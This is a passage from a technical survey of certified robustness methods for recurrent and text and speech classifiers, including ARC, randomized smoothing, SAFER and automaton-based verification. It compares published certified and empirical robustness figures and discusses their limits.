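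The first part covers versions in which the attacker did not change word $j$, and the second covers versions in which rule $k$ has just replaced the last $s_k$ original words with $t_k$ new ones from the list $f_k$. $S_{k\downarrow}$ is $S$ with one fewer use of rule $k$. A substitution has $s = t = 1$, a deletion has $s = 1$ and $t = 0$, and a duplication has $s = 1$ and $t = 2$.

If one of the first two words of "to the movie" is deleted, the LSTM has read either "the" or "to" before it reaches "movie", so it has two possible states. ARC computes these two states exactly, but the number of states would multiply over a long text. It therefore encloses both states in one box and performs a single LSTM update for "movie", starting from the whole box. If one state has a coordinate between 1 and 2 and the other has it between 10 and 12, the box runs from 1 to 12 and includes many values that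 neither state can take. In exchange for this lost precision, the number of LSTM updates grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

### Robust networks that get no certificate

Zhang and colleagues tested ARC on SST2, a set of single-sentence film reviews. Because the sentences are short and few changes are allowed, they could also run the network on every permitted version of each review and count how many reviews are truly robust. Few other studies of recurrent networks have this count to compare with the number certified. The table shows percentages of all test reviews for the LSTM, with up to two uses of each rule. "Attack training" means training on examples found by HotFlip, an attack that uses gradients to choose its changes.

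| Permitted changes | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust by exhaustive test | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete, substitute | Normal | 84.6 | 68.9 | 4.6 |
| | Attack training | 84.0 | 74.6 | 4.3 |
| | ARC | 82.5 | 77.0 | 72.5 |
| Duplicate, substitute | Normal | 84.6 | 55.1 | 0.5 |
| | Attack training | 82.5 | 62.0 | 0.0 |
| | ARC | 80.2 | 64.0 | 55.4 |
| Delete, duplicate | Normal | 84.6 | 65.2 | 1.2 |
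| | Attack training | 84.4 | 68.7 | 0.0 |
| | ARC | 82.6 | 74.6 | 69.4 |

Deletions here apply only to common words such as "and" and "of". In the first group, ARC's training raises certified accuracy by 68 points over normal training, but raises true robustness by only 8. Almost all of the improvement in certified accuracy therefore comes from making the network easier to certify. In the second group, the networks produced by attack training and ARC differ by two points in true robustness, but certified accuracy is 0% with attack training and 55.4% with ARC.

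The methods rank differently in a similar comparison on IMDB. Zhang and colleagues trained bidirectional LSTMs with their own method, with Jia and colleagues' method, and with ASCC, which trains against attacks found among blends of the synonyms' vectors. They computed all the certificates with ARC.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust to one substitution | Certified for one | Robust to two | Certified for two |
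|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 76.8 | 71.0 | 67.0 | 68.3 | 64.8 |
| ASCC | 82.8 | 81.5 | 0.0 | 80.8 | 0.0 |
| ARC | 87.7 / 86.3 | 82.6 | 77.8 | 78.2 | 71.0 |

ARC has two clean accuracies because it trains a separate network for each limit. With two substitutions, the ASCC network is the most robust of the three, but ARC cannot certify any reviews for it. Someone who needs a guarantee for a particular review still has reason to prefer the ARC network, because exhaustive testing soon becomes impossible as the limits rise. The comparison also puts Jia and colleagues' method at a disadvantage, because that method prepares the network for any number of substitutions and so loses more accuracy.

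Raising the limits also loosens the bounds. Zhang and colleagues took the LSTM that they had trained against two duplications and two substitutions and varied both limits together:

| Limit on each rule | Robust by exhaustive test | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.3 | 63.7 |
| 2 | 64.0 | 55.4 |
| 3 | 61.9 | 49.5 |
| 4 | – | 45.0 |
| 5 | – | 41.7 |

As the limit rises from one to three, certified accuracy falls by 14 points and true robustness by about 5, so looser bounds cause more of the decline in certified accuracy than greater fragility. At a limit of five, the largest set in the test data has about $10^{10}$ versions, too many to check one by one.

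Training a network with ARC also suits it to ARC's interval bounds. Zhang and colleagues ran ARC and POPQORN on the first 100 SST2 reviews, allowing up to three substitutions, with one normally trained network and one trained with ARC. ARC certified 5% of reviews for the normal network and 67% for the ARC-trained one. POPQORN certified 28% for the normal network and 22% for the ARC-trained one, though it crashed on 45% of the reviews for the latter. POPQORN's task was also harder because its bounds had to cover a whole ball reaching as far as the most distant synonym. Even so, its tilted planes certified more reviews than ARC's intervals did on the normal network, which was not trained for intervals.

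### The distance to a word that changes the answer

Another way to connect word vectors to real words is to measure how far away the replacements are. In *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020) define the maximal safe radius as the distance from a text to the nearest point where the classifier's answer changes. They compute a certified radius, which is a lower bound on this distance, with POPQORN for LSTMs and a related verifier, CNN-Cert, for CNNs. The distance to any real word that changes the answer is an upper bound.

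A replacement closer than the lower bound is certainly safe. In the paper's example, "strange" can safely become "odd". The method gives no guarantee about "timeless" because it lies between the two bounds.

The upper bounds come from Monte Carlo tree search, which tries replacements and spends more time on the words whose replacement lowers the classifier's confidence most. The search draws on up to 1,000 or 10,000 nearby words and keeps those that fit grammatically, a much looser rule than a synonym list. In one successful replacement, "China" became "U.S." in a technology story, and the classifier then labelled the story as world news. This is not obviously the same kind of mistake as misreading a synonym.

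The table shows their averages for single-word replacements with 50-coordinate GloVe vectors, as fractions of the largest possible distance between two vectors. The averages combine results from the two verifiers, so they do not describe LSTMs alone. SST consists of film reviews, and AG News and NEWS of news items.

| Dataset | Mean lower bound | Mean upper bound | Words with a successful replacement |
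|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.018 | 0.951 | 5.1% |
| AG News | 0.005 | 0.898 | 10.8% |
| SST | 0.007 | 0.646 | 37.4% |
| NEWS | 0.001 | 0.679 | 34.0% |

Much of the large gap between the bounds comes from a convention. When the search finds no successful replacement for a word, La Malfa and colleagues set that word's upper bound to the maximum distance, 1. Their description of the last column is ambiguous, but the numbers fit the reading given here. On that reading, 62.6% of words in SST contribute a 1 and the others have a mean distance of only about 0.05, so the mean upper bound mostly reflects the share of words for which the search failed.

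For some words, the lower bound is greater than the maximum distance to any other word in the vocabulary. Replacing such a word alone with any other, synonym or not, therefore cannot change the answer. La Malfa and colleagues present such proofs only for CNNs on IMDB reviews, with word vectors of five or ten coordinates learned along with the task. These vectors capture little beyond whether a word is favourable or unfavourable. Lower bounds shrink quickly as the vectors gain coordinates. For CNNs on SST, the mean falls from 0.278 with five coordinates to 0.002 with 100.

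They find smaller lower bounds for the first words of a text in LSTMs but not in CNNs, and conclude that recurrent networks are less robust to changes at the start. But the bounds could be smaller there because they are looser, as with Du and colleagues' toxic comments. The CNN results don't show which explanation is right, because in a CNN neither the change nor the relaxation error passes from word to word along the text.

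### Checking every version

With a low enough limit on the number of changed words, a verifier doesn't need relaxations. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, simply run the classifier on every version. The number of versions with exactly $r$ changed words out of $n$, each with $v$ replacements, is at most

$$\binom{n}{r}v^r.$$

Changing four words in a 20-word review, with five possible replacements per word, gives about 3 million combinations. The method is sound and complete. Yang and colleagues tested it on a normally trained bidirectional LSTM with 150 hidden units, using about 200 sampled texts per dataset. MR contains short film reviews. SNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the classifier must decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither.

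| Dataset | Average length | 1 word | 2 words | 3 words | 4 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 20 | 64.0% | 42.0% | 28.0% | 22.0% |
| IMDB | 215 | 84.4% | 68.0% | 54.5% | – |
| SNLI | 8 | 43.1% | 23.1% | 17.5% | 15.4% |

The samples may include texts that the network already misclassifies, so it is unclear whether these figures are certified rates or certified accuracies. Either way, they show how many robust texts interval bounds can fail to certify. Jia and colleagues certified 0.0% of reviews for their normally trained LSTM, although most of the difference between that result and these figures could also arise because their attacker can change every word. The exhaustive results on SST2 are better evidence because both figures cover the same versions of the same reviews.

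Predictions on the longer IMDB reviews hold up better against a fixed number of changed words, but one word is less than 0.5% of an average IMDB review and 5% of an average MR review. When Yang and colleagues let an attack change up to a quarter of the words, it fooled the LSTM on 98.9% of IMDB reviews and needed to change only about seven words on average, or 3.1% of the review. Checking all the ways to change just three words took 16 minutes for an average certified review.

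They also drew 5,000 random versions of each text, again changing up to a quarter of the words. For 79% of the MR texts, the LSTM correctly classified more than 90% of the versions. The 79% is an estimate from sampling, unlike the results in the table. So most random choices of synonyms are harmless, even for a network that an attacker can usually fool.

### Whose synonyms?

Yang and colleagues took replacement words from HowNet, a dictionary that breaks meanings into basic units, and kept the five most similar words for each position. Jia and colleagues used up to eight neighbours in a vector space. A certificate for one list does not cover words that appear only in the other.

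For a fixed network, removing words from the synonym lists can only shrink the boxes, so an interval verifier will certify at least as many reviews. With empty lists, certified accuracy equals clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues' bidirectional LSTM on IMDB has a certified accuracy of 71.0% for two substitutions with Jia and colleagues' synonyms. A network trained in the same way reaches 79.6% with the synonyms from SAFER, a method based on random sampling. The rest of the set-up changed too, so the lists may not explain all of the difference.

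A network can also learn to exploit gaps in a list during training. Jia and colleagues noticed that a network could reach high certified accuracy by relying on words the attacker is not allowed to change, so they deleted every word outside the vocabulary of their synonym source before the network saw the review. But they kept the 24,389 words in that vocabulary that have no neighbours, and certified training still rewards a network for relying on them. If a network does rely on them, part of its certified accuracy reflects what the list leaves out, and a longer list would reveal this.

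### Edits to single characters

A limit on edit distance avoids the need for a synonym list. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, explain that boxes in fixed positions fail even if the attacker only replaces characters, because any character might change. Every position therefore needs a box that covers the whole alphabet, and together the boxes contain every text of that length.

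LipsLev calculates a constant $G$, the most that one edit can change the margin between two classes. If the margin on the original text is $g$, up to $\lfloor g/G \rfloor$ edits cannot change the classifier's answer. With a margin of 2.5 and a constant of 1, for example, the answer stays the same after any two edits. On AG News, LipsLev achieved a certified accuracy of 38.80% for one edit and 13.93% for two.

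These results are for convolutional classifiers. Abad Rocamora and colleagues obtain the constant by multiplying one factor for each layer, and the number of layers stays the same however long the text is. In a recurrent network, an edit to the first character passes through every later update, so a constant built this way could grow with each character and soon become too large to certify anything. ARC's rules could describe a single-character edit to an LSTM's input, and because ARC counts the changes, it would need a box covering the whole alphabet at only one position at a time. But it would still have to merge the states for every possible position of the edit, and a text has many more characters than words.

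## Certificates that rest on random sampling

Most of the verifiers described so far trace a perturbation through every update of the network. Randomized smoothing avoids this by changing the classifier. It runs the original network (the base classifier) on many randomly altered copies of the input and returns the class with the most votes. A small change to the input barely changes the distribution of these copies, so it cannot change the winning class if the majority is large enough.

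### From votes to a radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, alter the copies by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every number in the input. If $f$ is the base classifier, the smoothed classifier is

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\left(f(x+\eta) = c\right), \qquad \eta \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Let $p_A$ be a lower bound on the winning class's share of the votes and $p_B$ an upper bound on the share of any other class. No change with an L2 size below

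$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the winner. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.5)$ is 0 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28.

The proof uses the base classifier that a given change $\delta$ would hurt most. With two classes, this classifier's boundary is a plane perpendicular to $\delta$. The change lowers the winner's share from $p_A$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$, which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. For any other base classifier with the same initial share, the winner's share after the change is at least as large.

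Nobody can compute a neural network's vote shares exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them. They use 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning class, then 100,000 fresh copies to find a lower bound, $p_A$, on its share that holds with 99.9% confidence. They set $p_B$, the upper bound on the runner-up's share, to $1 - p_A$.

Suppose the input is a handwritten 4, $\sigma$ is 0.25, and 90,000 of the 100,000 copies get the label 4. The lower bound on the share of copies labeled 4 is 0.897, and the radius is 0.25 × 1.265, or about 0.316. With only 1,000 copies and the same 90% share, the lower bound drops to 0.867 and the radius to 0.28.

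The 99.9% confidence level refers to the random draw of the copies. At most one run in 1,000 returns a radius within which the smoothed classifier is not robust. A valid radius covers every change up to that size, including changes chosen by an attacker with full knowledge of the network.

Sampling also limits the radius. Even if the network gives all 100,000 copies the same label, the method can certify a radius of only 3.81$\sigma$. With 1,000 copies, the limit is 2.46$\sigma$. A larger $\sigma$ raises the limit but makes the copies harder to classify. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a network tested by Cohen and colleagues had a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5 and classified 67% of unaltered images correctly. At a radius of 3.0, the best network had a certified accuracy of 12% and classified 44% of unaltered images correctly.

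The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. In the digit example, the noise has an L2 size of about 7, which is 22 times the radius of 0.316. A change of 0.316 spread evenly over the 784 pixels moves each pixel by only 0.011. Because the noise is so large, the base classifier has to be trained on noisy images, or too many of its votes will be wrong.

Sampling with Gaussian noise gives a certificate for an L2 ball around the input, but the vote shares alone are not enough to certify a larger region. Researchers have tried other noise distributions to certify regions of other shapes, according to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022).

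### SAFER: votes over random synonyms

Gaussian noise can't be added to words, so *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) replaces words at random. It assumes an attacker who may swap every word in a review for a synonym, defined as a word whose vector points in nearly the same direction. The method also gives each word a larger sampling set, which contains the 100 words most similar to it among those reachable through chains of synonyms, or all of them if there are fewer than 100. To make each random copy of the review, the method replaces every word with one drawn uniformly from its sampling set.

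The guarantee depends on how much the sampling sets of synonyms overlap. For a word $x$, let $q_x$ be the smallest share of its sampling set that it has in common with the set of any of its synonyms. If the attacker may change every word, no class's share of the votes can move by more than

$$q_X = 1 - \prod_{x} q_x.$$

The true class's score can fall by at most $q_X$ and any other class's score can rise by at most $q_X$, so the review is safe if the true class leads by more than $2q_X$.

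An invented review has two replaceable words, whose sampling sets overlap with those of their synonyms by at least 95% and 90%. Swapping in synonyms can change each class's vote share by at most 1 − 0.95 × 0.90, or 14.5 percentage points. The true class could lose that much while the other class gains it, so it needs a lead of 29 points. Ye and colleagues draw 5,000 randomly altered copies and allow a 1% chance of a false certificate, which raises the required lead to 33.6 points for a task with two classes. If 4,200 copies get the right label and 800 the wrong one, the lead is 68 points and the review is certified. With ten replaceable words and overlaps of 90%, the shares could change by 65 points, so even a lead of 100 points would not be enough.

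Certificates for long reviews are possible because many overlaps are complete. If the chains of synonyms connect fewer than 100 words, all those words have the same sampling set, and swapping one for another has no effect on the vote. The cap of 100 avoids the huge groups of connected words that put Jia and colleagues off giving synonyms a single vector. Ye and colleagues varied the cap for a convolutional network on IMDB:

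| Largest sampling set | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 88.47% | 65.58% |
| 50 words | 88.48% | 77.32% |
| 100 words | 88.09% | 81.16% |
| 250 words | 84.83% | 79.98% |
| 1,000 words | 67.54% | 65.13% |

Larger sets overlap more, so the two accuracies converge, but the copies also stray further from what the reviewer wrote.

With the same kind of network and the same synonyms, Jia and colleagues' certified training reached 79.74% on IMDB. The 1.4-point difference is smaller than the sampling error, which is about two points either way for a test on 1,250 reviews. The gap is clearer on Amazon reviews, which have five possible labels. SAFER certified 24.92% of 6,500 reviews, while the interval method certified 14.00%.

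The best result on IMDB, 87.35%, came from BERT, a large pretrained language model without recurrence. Ye and colleagues did not test a recurrent network. Their method needs only the labels that a classifier returns, so it would work on an LSTM without modification. The number of reviews it would certify depends on how often the LSTM can still classify a review correctly after words throughout it are randomly replaced.

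### Transcription: a certificate in principle

A vote works when there are few possible answers, but a transcription system can produce any sentence. Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, found that 100 noisy copies of a recording typically gave 100 different transcripts. They therefore used ROVER, a program that aligns several transcripts in time and picks the most common word at each position.

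They applied this defence to DeepSpeech2, which has recurrent layers, and to a Transformer, which has none. Their main measure is the word error rate, the number of word edits needed to correct a transcript divided by the number of words in the correct text. Adding noise at the higher of two levels raised DeepSpeech2's error rate from 9.7% to 63%. After they fine-tuned it on noisy speech and combined 16 transcripts, the rate fell to 12%.

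They then ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on 100 recordings, adapting it to the defence by averaging gradients over 16 noisy runs. The attack needed a perturbation 27 dB below the speech to make the undefended DeepSpeech2 produce a chosen sentence. For the fine-tuned system with the louder noise, the perturbation had to be only 8 dB below the speech, which is about nine times the amplitude and plainly audible. The attack still succeeded, and a better attack might succeed with a smaller perturbation. They tested the Transformer only against attacks that aim to garble the transcript.

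These figures come from measurements, but Olivier and Raj also prove a certificate. If a noisy run on a recording has a probability $p$ above one half of giving a transcript within a word error rate of $k$ from some sentence, then a noisy run will still do so more often than not after any change to the recording with an L2 size below $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Olivier and Raj say that computing the certificate takes thousands of runs per recording, which they consider impractical for large models. The certificate covers only a single noisy run, so a vote over 16 copies would need its own analysis.

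Even with unlimited computing time, the certificate would cover only very quiet changes. For a ten-second recording with 16,000 samples a second, the noise has an L2 size of about 400$\sigma$. A probability of 0.9 gives a radius of 1.28$\sigma$, which is 50 dB lower. Olivier and Raj put their louder noise 7 to 11 dB below the speech, so the certificate would cover changes about 57 to 61 dB below the speech. The attack succeeded with much louder changes, at 8 dB.

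### Learning an automaton from the network

Sampling can also test a recurrent network without turning it into a voting system. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2020) considers networks that read a string of symbols and accept or reject it. The user writes the rule the network should obey as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that moves between them as it reads each symbol. For a network trained to recognise valid XML documents, the rule might be that a closing tag must eventually follow every opening tag. The goal is to show that the network accepts no string that breaks the rule.

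A learning algorithm called L* queries the network on chosen strings and builds a second automaton that imitates it. Standard software can compare two automata exactly. If the imitation accepts a string that breaks the rule, the program runs the network on that string. If the network accepts it too, the error is real. Otherwise the imitation is wrong, and L* corrects it. If the imitation obeys the rule, the program draws random strings, looking for one that the network accepts and the imitation rejects. If it finds one, L* corrects the imitation again. If it finds none, the search ends with a statistical guarantee.

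That guarantee has two parameters, $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$. With probability at least $1-\gamma$, a random string has less than an $\varepsilon$ chance of being one that the network wrongly accepts. Khmelnitsky and colleagues appear to swap the two in their formula for the number of random strings to test in plain sampling. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, the formula gives 1,520 strings, but a network that wrongly accepts one string in 1,000 would pass that many tests 22% of the time. Reducing this to 5% takes 2,995 strings.

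The larger limitation is that an attacker deliberately looks for strings the network gets wrong, while the test samples strings at random. If a perturbation set has $10^{10}$ members and the network gets 0.1% of them wrong, an attacker has ten million to choose from. Yang and colleagues' LSTM, for instance, withstood most random synonym choices but few deliberate attacks. By default, the sampling also draws symbols with equal probability, which is a poor model of English text.

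The method is better at finding errors. Khmelnitsky and colleagues report that it finds misclassified strings faster than random testing. A loop in the learned automaton can also reveal a family of errors, because repeating part of a misclassified string produces more misclassified strings. They later extended the approach to perturbed inputs in *Property-Directed Verification and Robustness Certification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021).

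### Polyhedra first, sampling second

*Qualitative and Quantitative Model Checking Against Recurrent Neural Networks* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) objects that statistical checking with automata cannot determine whether a region of inputs is robust. Its program, BPMC2, first tries to do so without sampling. It represents the permitted input sequences as polyhedra, shapes with flat faces, and passes them through a ReLU network one step at a time. Each ReLU can cut a polyhedron in two, and the number of corners grows rapidly, so the program replaces complicated polyhedra with simpler ones that enclose them. If the whole output region satisfies the property, so does the output for every permitted input.

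When the property fails, the program estimates the share of reachable outputs that satisfy it. It samples points around the output region and traces each one back to check that some permitted input produces it. Estimating the share to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes 18,445 samples.

In one test, raising a single input number by up to 0.05 never changed the network's answer. With a limit of 0.10, the answer was no longer safe, and 70.5% of the output region kept the right class. Liang and colleagues define this percentage by the volume of outputs. It can differ from the share of perturbed inputs that the network classifies correctly, because a network can map most of its inputs to a small part of the output region. If 90% of the inputs led to outputs between 0 and 0.09, all correct, and the other 10% led to outputs spread over 0.09 to 1, all wrong, the program would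 report 9%.

Liang and colleagues tested five ReLU networks with random weights and at most ten units per layer, on sequences of three or six steps. They did not test speech or text, and they say that networks of practical size will need further work.

### What sampling can and cannot replace

A smoothing certificate and a deterministic one can give different results for the same LSTM and both be correct, because they apply to different classifiers. The speech certificates that Ryou and colleagues computed apply to the network itself, run once on the recording. A smoothing certificate applies to the network's vote over many noisy copies of the recording. The network might mislabel the original even if it labels 90% of the noisy copies correctly. For the same reason, an attack on the network alone does not put an upper limit on the robustness of the smoothed classifier. Ye and colleagues'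 attack left an ordinary BERT with 20.1% accuracy, while their smoothed version had a certified accuracy of 87.35%.

Someone who has already deployed an LSTM and wants to know whether a given perturbation can change its output needs a deterministic verifier. Smoothing suits someone who can still choose which system to use and can accept the extra runs. It needs no bounding planes for the gates and has no relaxation error to build up from step to step, so a larger network takes longer to run but is no harder to analyse. Smoothing also works when the weights are secret, as long as the network can be queried.

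The certificate describes an ideal vote over infinitely many copies, but a real system uses a few hundred or thousand and abstains when the result is close. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier abstained on 12% of unaltered images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. They warn that an attacker who stays just inside the certified radius can push the vote towards a tie. The real classifier might then abstain, even though the ideal one would still give the right answer.

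## Experiments that change one condition at a time

Most pairs of published results come from tests that differ in several conditions, so comparing them cannot show which condition caused the difference in results. A few studies have changed one condition and kept the others as constant as possible. A network with more frames or layers has to be retrained, which changes its weights. Tests that change only the verifier or the perturbation are the easiest to interpret because they keep the same weights.

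### Frames, layers and width

Ryou and colleagues trained six LSTMs on MNIST digits and ran Prover on the first 100 images that each network classified correctly. Every pixel could change by up to 0.01. They ran Prover both with a single best-fit plane for each bound ("fixed planes" below) and with the learned mix of planes.

| Frames | Units per layer | Layers | Accuracy | Certified, fixed planes | Certified, learned planes | Running time, learned planes |
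|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 96.1% | 89% | 91% | 14.5 s |
| 4 | 32 | 2 | 96.7% | 73% | 92% | 29.1 s |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 95.8% | 65% | 95% | 43.1 s |
| 4 | 64 | 1 | 97.3% | 92% | 93% | 27.0 s |
| 4 | 128 | 1 | 97.1% | 95% | 95% | 52.4 s |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 96.5% | 56% | 63% | 32.1 s |

Cutting the image into seven frames instead of four lowers the certified rate from 91% to 63%, even with learned planes. Under L-infinity, the attacker gains nothing from the extra cuts. Ryou and colleagues attribute the drop to precision lost at every frame. In Ko and colleagues' attacks, a 32-unit LSTM with seven frames was no easier to fool than one with four, which fits this explanation. But those networks had different weights from Ryou and colleagues' networks, and we can learn little from a mean about the few images that a change of 0.01 might flip.

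The effect of depth on the certified rate depends on the verifier. As the network goes from one layer to three, the rate falls from 89% to 65% with fixed planes but rises from 91% to 95% with learned planes. Both versions of Prover are sound, so at least 95 of the 100 images are robust for the three-layer network. Its true rate can therefore be at most 5 points lower than the one-layer network's, and at least 19 points of the 24-point fall with fixed planes must come from looser bounds rather than lower robustness.

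Ryou and colleagues suggest that a deeper network gives the optimizer more planes to mix and so more ways to find a proof. That may be right, but the rise from 91% to 95% is only four images, and chance differences in training or in the sample could produce it. Chance could also explain the small gains from 32 to 128 units, though they point in the same direction as Ko and colleagues' results on width.

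Ryou and colleagues also varied the perturbation size for an LSTM with four frames and two layers of 32 units. At 0.013, fixed planes certify 39% of the images and learned planes 89%, which are 34 and 3 points lower than their rates at 0.01 in the table. Making the perturbation 30% larger thus increases the advantage of learned planes from 19 points to 50, so the measured advantage depends on the size an experimenter chooses.

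In a smaller test, Ryou and colleagues perturbed one frame at a time on ten images and searched for each frame's certified radius. Early frames had smaller radii than late ones with all three verifiers (POPQORN and the two versions of Prover). Frame content is unlikely to fully explain this, because with seven frames the first and last hold the image's top and bottom four rows, which are mostly blank in MNIST. Ryou and colleagues point to relaxation error but, as with the early words of toxic comments, the radii alone cannot rule out that the network itself is more sensitive to changes in early frames.

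### Sequence length under a fixed budget of splits

Lin and Hong tested longer sequences and counted how many failed proofs succeeded after splitting neurons, rather than a certified rate. For each input, they started at an L2 radius of 0.005 per step and raised it in increments of 0.001, up to 0.1, until the bounds without splitting first failed. They then split neurons and tried again at that radius, counting the input as recovered if the proof succeeded.

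The experiments used the first 50 inputs of each dataset, including any the network misclassified, and tested whether its answer could be proved not to change. A recovered input may therefore be one that the network provably keeps getting wrong.

One dataset was CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, which they reshaped into sequences of 8 to 32 steps. Another was the pen-stroke version of MNIST, with 30 to 45 steps. The table adds up their counts for plain networks with 16, 32 and 64 hidden units. Each cell gives the number of inputs recovered, followed by the number for which the bounds without splitting had failed.

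| Dataset | Steps | ReLU networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 89 of 140 | 93 of 150 |
| | 12 | 62 of 147 | 76 of 150 |
| | 24 | 47 of 150 | 45 of 150 |
| | 32 | 47 of 150 | 30 of 150 |
| Pen strokes | 30 | 54 of 150 | 58 of 150 |
| | 35 | 38 of 150 | 36 of 150 |
| | 40 | 37 of 150 | 26 of 150 |
| | 45 | 19 of 150 | 31 of 150 |

Recoveries become rarer as sequences lengthen, with one exception among the tanh networks on pen strokes. Lin and Hong explain that a fixed number of splits removes a smaller share of the error that builds up over a longer sequence. A network with 16 units has 128 hidden neurons over 8 steps and 512 over 32, but the limit stays at 31 splits. The decline is partly due to this limit, and a higher one might recover more of the long sequences.

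The counts are also a poor measure of how far splitting extends a certificate. Suppose the bounds without splitting certify an input up to 0.019 and fail at 0.020. If splitting succeeds at 0.020, the input counts as recovered, although the proven gain is only 0.001. Another input that splitting certifies up to 0.040 would count the same.

Lin and Hong also tested small LSTMs that read MNIST digits in one, two, four or seven steps. They trained networks with 4, 8, 16 and 32 units, giving 200 network-image pairs for each number of steps. An image that never triggered splitting must have been certified up to a radius of 0.1, so their counts also give a rate at that fixed radius.

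| Steps | Certified up to 0.1 without splitting | Failed at some radius | Recovered by splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73 | 127 | 70 |
| 2 | 24 | 176 | 112 |
| 4 | 0 | 200 | 89 |
| 7 | 0 | 200 | 42 |

Splitting recovers 64% of the failures at two steps and 21% at seven. At a radius of 0.1, the bounds without splitting certify 73 of the 200 combinations at one step and none at four. But the L2 limit applies to each step, so a longer sequence also lets the attacker make a larger total change. Ryou and colleagues avoid this problem by using L-infinity in their comparison of four and seven frames.

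The effect of width on these LSTMs is also easy to misread, because the widest network has fewer failures for splitting to recover. Lin and Hong report that recoveries peak at around 8 units and decline for the widest network. Over all four lengths, splitting recovers 98 of 189 failures with 8 units and 63 of 150 with 32. When the 32-unit network reads the digit in a single step, only 16 of the 50 images fail, and splitting recovers 14 of them. Lin and Hong warn that the first 50 images may not represent the test set, and that measuring variation between networks would take repeated training.

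### One frame or all of them

A certificate that covers changes to only one frame at a time does not rule out adversarial examples that change several frames. If an input has two frames of one number each, the one-frame perturbation set is a cross and the all-frame set is the square around it, so the certificate does not cover the corners of the square. For example, if the margin is $1 - d_1 - d_2$, where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the changes to the two frames, each limited to 0.6, then changing one frame leaves a margin of at least 0.4, but changing both can lower it to −0.2.

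A simplified calculation shows how much the radius should shrink when all frames may move. Suppose the margin is $g$ and a change of size $\varepsilon$ to frame $k$ can lower it by at most $s_k\varepsilon$. Then

$$\varepsilon_{\text{one}} = \frac{g}{\max_k s_k}, \qquad \varepsilon_{\text{all}} = \frac{g}{\sum_k s_k}, \qquad \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{all}}}{\varepsilon_{\text{one}}} = \frac{\max_k s_k}{\sum_k s_k}.$$

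With 14 equally sensitive frames, the all-frame radius is one fourteenth (about 7%) of the one-frame radius. If one frame accounts for nearly all the sensitivity, the two radii are almost equal.

Du and colleagues ran what they call a preliminary test of this on their plain networks for digits. The last column compares each mean with the one-frame mean they found earlier for the same network.

| Frames | Hidden units | Mean all-frame radius | Share of the one-frame radius |
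|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 0.0126 | 80% |
| 2 | 64 | 0.0130 | 86% |
| 4 | 32 | 0.0044 | 20% |
| 4 | 64 | 0.0047 | 84% |
| 7 | 32 | 0.0044 | 119% |
| 7 | 64 | 0.0017 | 94% |
| 14 | 32 | 0.0127 | 47% |
| 14 | 64 | 0.0074 | 45% |

The all-frame radius cannot be 119% of the one-frame radius, because it should never exceed the one-frame radius, which averages 0.0037 for this network. Du and colleagues drew 1,000 inputs for each test, so the sampling error is about 0.0001, far less than the 0.0007 gap between the two radii.

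A copying error is the likely cause. In the copy of the paper hosted by Zhejiang University, the row for 4 frames and 32 units gives 0.0044 as the mean, the standard deviation and the running time in seconds. The other networks took between 7 and 34 seconds. The row for 7 frames and 32 units also has 0.0044 as its mean and standard deviation. The same number seems to have been copied into both rows, so neither is usable.

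The other six rows suggest that restricting the attacker to one frame makes these networks look more robust, but by less than one might expect. The all-frame radius is at least 80% of the one-frame radius for sequences of up to seven frames, and a little under half of it for sequences of 14. By the calculation above, one frame would account for most of the proven sensitivity in the shorter sequences. Du and colleagues did not repeat the test on text, where sequences are longer and the sensitivity may be spread over more words.

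### RNN-Guard: all-frame certificates for text

*RNN-Guard* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2023) certifies text classifiers when every word vector can change at once. (These are not the Zhang and colleagues who built ARC.) They describe the method as the first certified defence against attacks on several frames, though it was not the first verifier, because POPQORN and Prover had already certified digits with all frames changing.

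To offset the looser bounds that come with a larger perturbation set, RNN-Guard encloses the possible values in two shapes and keeps only their overlap. One is a zonotope like Cert-RNN's, and the other is a plain box. If the two give lower limits $l_m$ and $l_s$ and upper limits $u_m$ and $u_s$, the verifier uses

$$l = \max(l_m, l_s), \qquad u = \min(u_m, u_s).$$

In the earlier worked example, Cert-RNN's lines put the lower limit of a tanh output at −1.54. The box puts it at about −1.00, since tanh cannot go below −1. This tighter range gives better lines at the next step.

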